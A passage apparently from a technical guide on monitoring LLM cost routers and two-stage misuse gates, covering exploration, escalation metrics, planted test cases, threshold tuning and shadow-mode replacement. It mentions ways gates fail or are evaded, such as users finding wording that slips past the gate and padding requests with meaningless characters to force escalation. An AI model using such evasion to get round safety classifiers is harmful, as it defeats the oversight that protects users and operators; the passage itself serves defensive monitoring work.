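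*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well routers learn when they see only the result of the model they chose. The routers had ten models to choose from, and the benchmark score combined accuracy and price. Four routers that learned this way scored between 69.8 and 70.7. Always using DeepSeek's chat model scored 70.3, so learning barely helped. One of the four had nearly stopped using eight of the ten models. Routers that saw every model's result on every question scored 73.5 to 74.1, but the researchers fitted them on the benchmark itself, so this is an upper limit. The company's own product, which started with results from all ten models on a separate set of questions, scored 72.1.

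The two best of the four routers explored deliberately. One sometimes picked a model at random, and the other had to try each model a minimum number of times. When a cost router explores, a few customers get an answer from a model the router predicts will be worse. A misuse gate can explore without affecting anyone, by sending a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage and to human reviewers. The random audit can therefore also supply training data, as long as the team holds part of it out for testing.

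### What to watch

No single measurement is enough, because each can move for harmless reasons.

| Measurement | Change | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Overall escalation rate | Rises | Harder or unfamiliar traffic, an attempt to run up the bill, or a faulty gate |
| Overall escalation rate | Falls | Easier traffic, suppressed escalation, or a gate that is confidently wrong |
| One account's escalation rate | Rises sharply | Forced escalation, or a customer with harder work |
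| One account's escalation rate | Drops while the subject stays the same | The user may have found wording that gets past the gate |
| Share of escalated cases that the second stage confirms | Falls | More false alarms in the first stage, or more misses in the second |
| Share of escalated cases that the second stage confirms | Rises | More real attacks, or a first stage that now passes on only obvious ones |
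| Planted cases missed | Rises | The gate has become worse at kinds of attack the team knows |
| Planted cases missed | Stays near zero | The gate works on them, or it recognises the way the team writes them |

The escalation rate is useful for a cost router, but it barely changes when a cascade starts missing more rare harm. If the first stage in the example began to miss 10% of harmful requests instead of 5%, escalations would fall from 100,085 to 100,080. That drop would be lost in the ordinary daily variation, which is in the hundreds. With 300 planted cases, the same change would raise the misses from about 15 to about 30, which is unlikely to be chance.

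Escalation rates can also differ widely between customers. Kisielewicz and colleagues compared 21 websites that had enough harmless requests. Jev flagged none of the requests to 11 of them but 88% of those to another, because that site's software kept sending a stray pair of brackets. A new customer like this could raise the overall rate without any attack. Deliberate flooding can look similar, since adding about 3,000 meaningless characters to harmless requests made Clef escalate 97% of them.

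Because the second stage normally sees only the requests that the first stage flags, daily records can be used to measure how often the two stages agree on alarms, but not on clearances. The random audit can measure agreement on clearances. Disagreement is also a weak sign of new attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried escalating requests when two models disagreed about the risk, or when one model's answers varied with the wording of the question. Neither method caught significantly more attacks for the same number of false alarms.

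For a cost router, users' behaviour also provides evidence. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends tracking how often programmers undo a change, repeat a prompt or abandon a task. Logs of which model answered are also useful, because Elbakoury and colleagues report load tests in which a cascade could return an earlier draft that its checker had rejected when the large model failed.

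A jump in the measured rate of harm may come from labelling errors. Before trusting an unexpected rise, Dobi and colleagues label the same items again and have experts check the ones that most affect the estimate.

### When to reset the threshold and when to replace the gate

To find out whether a new threshold is enough, the team can compute the AUROC on recent planted cases and a random sample of cleared traffic. In *Escalate or Close*, ModernBERT had an average AUROC of 0.89 on unfamiliar traversal attacks, so the choice of threshold made a large difference. One training run escalated 6% of the attacks when the threshold allowed it to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 81% when the threshold allowed 5%. The character-sequence classifier had an AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing, so no threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate would have fixed it. A gate with an AUROC that low needs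 to be retrained on new data or replaced. Until then, a fixed rule can escalate every case of the type it misjudges.

Teams often choose a new threshold by having the strong model label a sample and picking a value that appears to meet their target. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) points out that one such method, SUPG, guarantees its target only for very large samples and can frequently miss it with the small samples people use. Teams can check for a miss with a second labelled sample that wasn't used to choose the threshold. Mistakes that both models make won't show up if the strong model provides all the labels, so people should label at least some of the sample.

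Upgrading the strong model can also make a sound gate outdated. If the new version is better or cheaper, it becomes worth escalating some questions that the weak model used to keep. If it can give more dangerous help, each miss does more damage, and a previously acceptable miss rate may now be too high. The team also has to retrain any probe for the new model and repeat the planted-fault test on a weak reviewer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* did not test whether a router still works after one of its two models changes, and notes that if it doesn't, every change means retraining the router. Elbakoury and colleagues add that a provider can change a model without changing its name, so the team should run the planted cases on a schedule as well as after announced upgrades.

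A team can test a replacement gate in *shadow mode*, where it records what it would have done while the old gate still decides. Requests that the old gate clears and the new one flags may be past misses, but this comparison can't reveal misses that both gates clear. Dobi and colleagues similarly run the old and new versions side by side whenever they replace the model that produces their risk scores. They expect both versions to give the same estimate of harm, with only the margin of error changing. After the switch, the team should keep the old gate ready. *Task-to-Model Optimization* recommends being able to return any single category of work to the previous model within minutes, so that a fault in one category doesn't force the team to undo the whole upgrade.
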